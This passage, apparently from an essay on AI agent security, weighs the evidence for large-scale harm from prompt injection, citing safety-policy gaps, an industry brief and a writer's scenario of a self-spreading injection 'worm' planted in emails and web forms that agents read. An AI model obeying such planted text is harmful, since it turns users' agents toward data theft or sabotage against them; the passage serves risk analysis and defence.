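This is decent evidence that no cheap, reliable method works at scale. It is weaker evidence that an attacker who needs only a few successes and doesn't care about profit would fail. People who want free computing power can also steal account keys, so they may never have tried very hard to hijack agents.

Hacking isn't one of the four threat models in Anthropic's safety policy, so the August report has no chapter or rating for it, even though hacking incidents influenced much of its content. The report therefore has no obvious place for the most likely form of large-scale harm from injection, a wave of data theft or sabotage through commercial agents. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' joint body, does acknowledge the problem in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), which lists defences against prompt injection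 and memory poisoning among the work developers still have to do.

### How much the lack of a major attack proves

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues for a sober view of the risk. Research on attacks against AI is extensive, but there are relatively few documented incidents, because attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers, which are cheaper and more reliable than sophisticated attacks tuned to a particular model. The known cases of prompt injection mostly involve exposed data and keys, often with no known victim, and security teams already have procedures for such incidents.

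However, the comparison with sophisticated attacks is slightly misleading, because a hostile sentence in an email costs no more to send than a phishing message and doesn't need to fool a person. Attackers could quickly turn to prompt injection once enough assistants can do something valuable without asking the user.

In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026), the security writer Miessler describes how large-scale harm might happen. In this scenario, an attacker has spent months or years collecting email addresses, web forms and other places where an AI might read a message, but hasn't struck yet because too few people have connected agents to their messages. Miessler expects that to change in late 2026 or early 2027, by which time freely available models may also match GPT-6.

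This scenario is plausible, but the absence of attacks isn't evidence for it, because there would also be no attacks if Miessler were wrong. Waiting is also risky for the attacker, because OpenAI has already begun to train its models against self-copying injections, and a text that works today may fail on next year's models.

Prompt injection still belongs in any serious threat model for agents, because it takes little effort, is widely known, and companies keep giving agents more power. The first injection to spread between two companies' products outside a test would be strong evidence that prompt injection can lead to large-scale harm, even if it only made their assistants reply in the wrong language.
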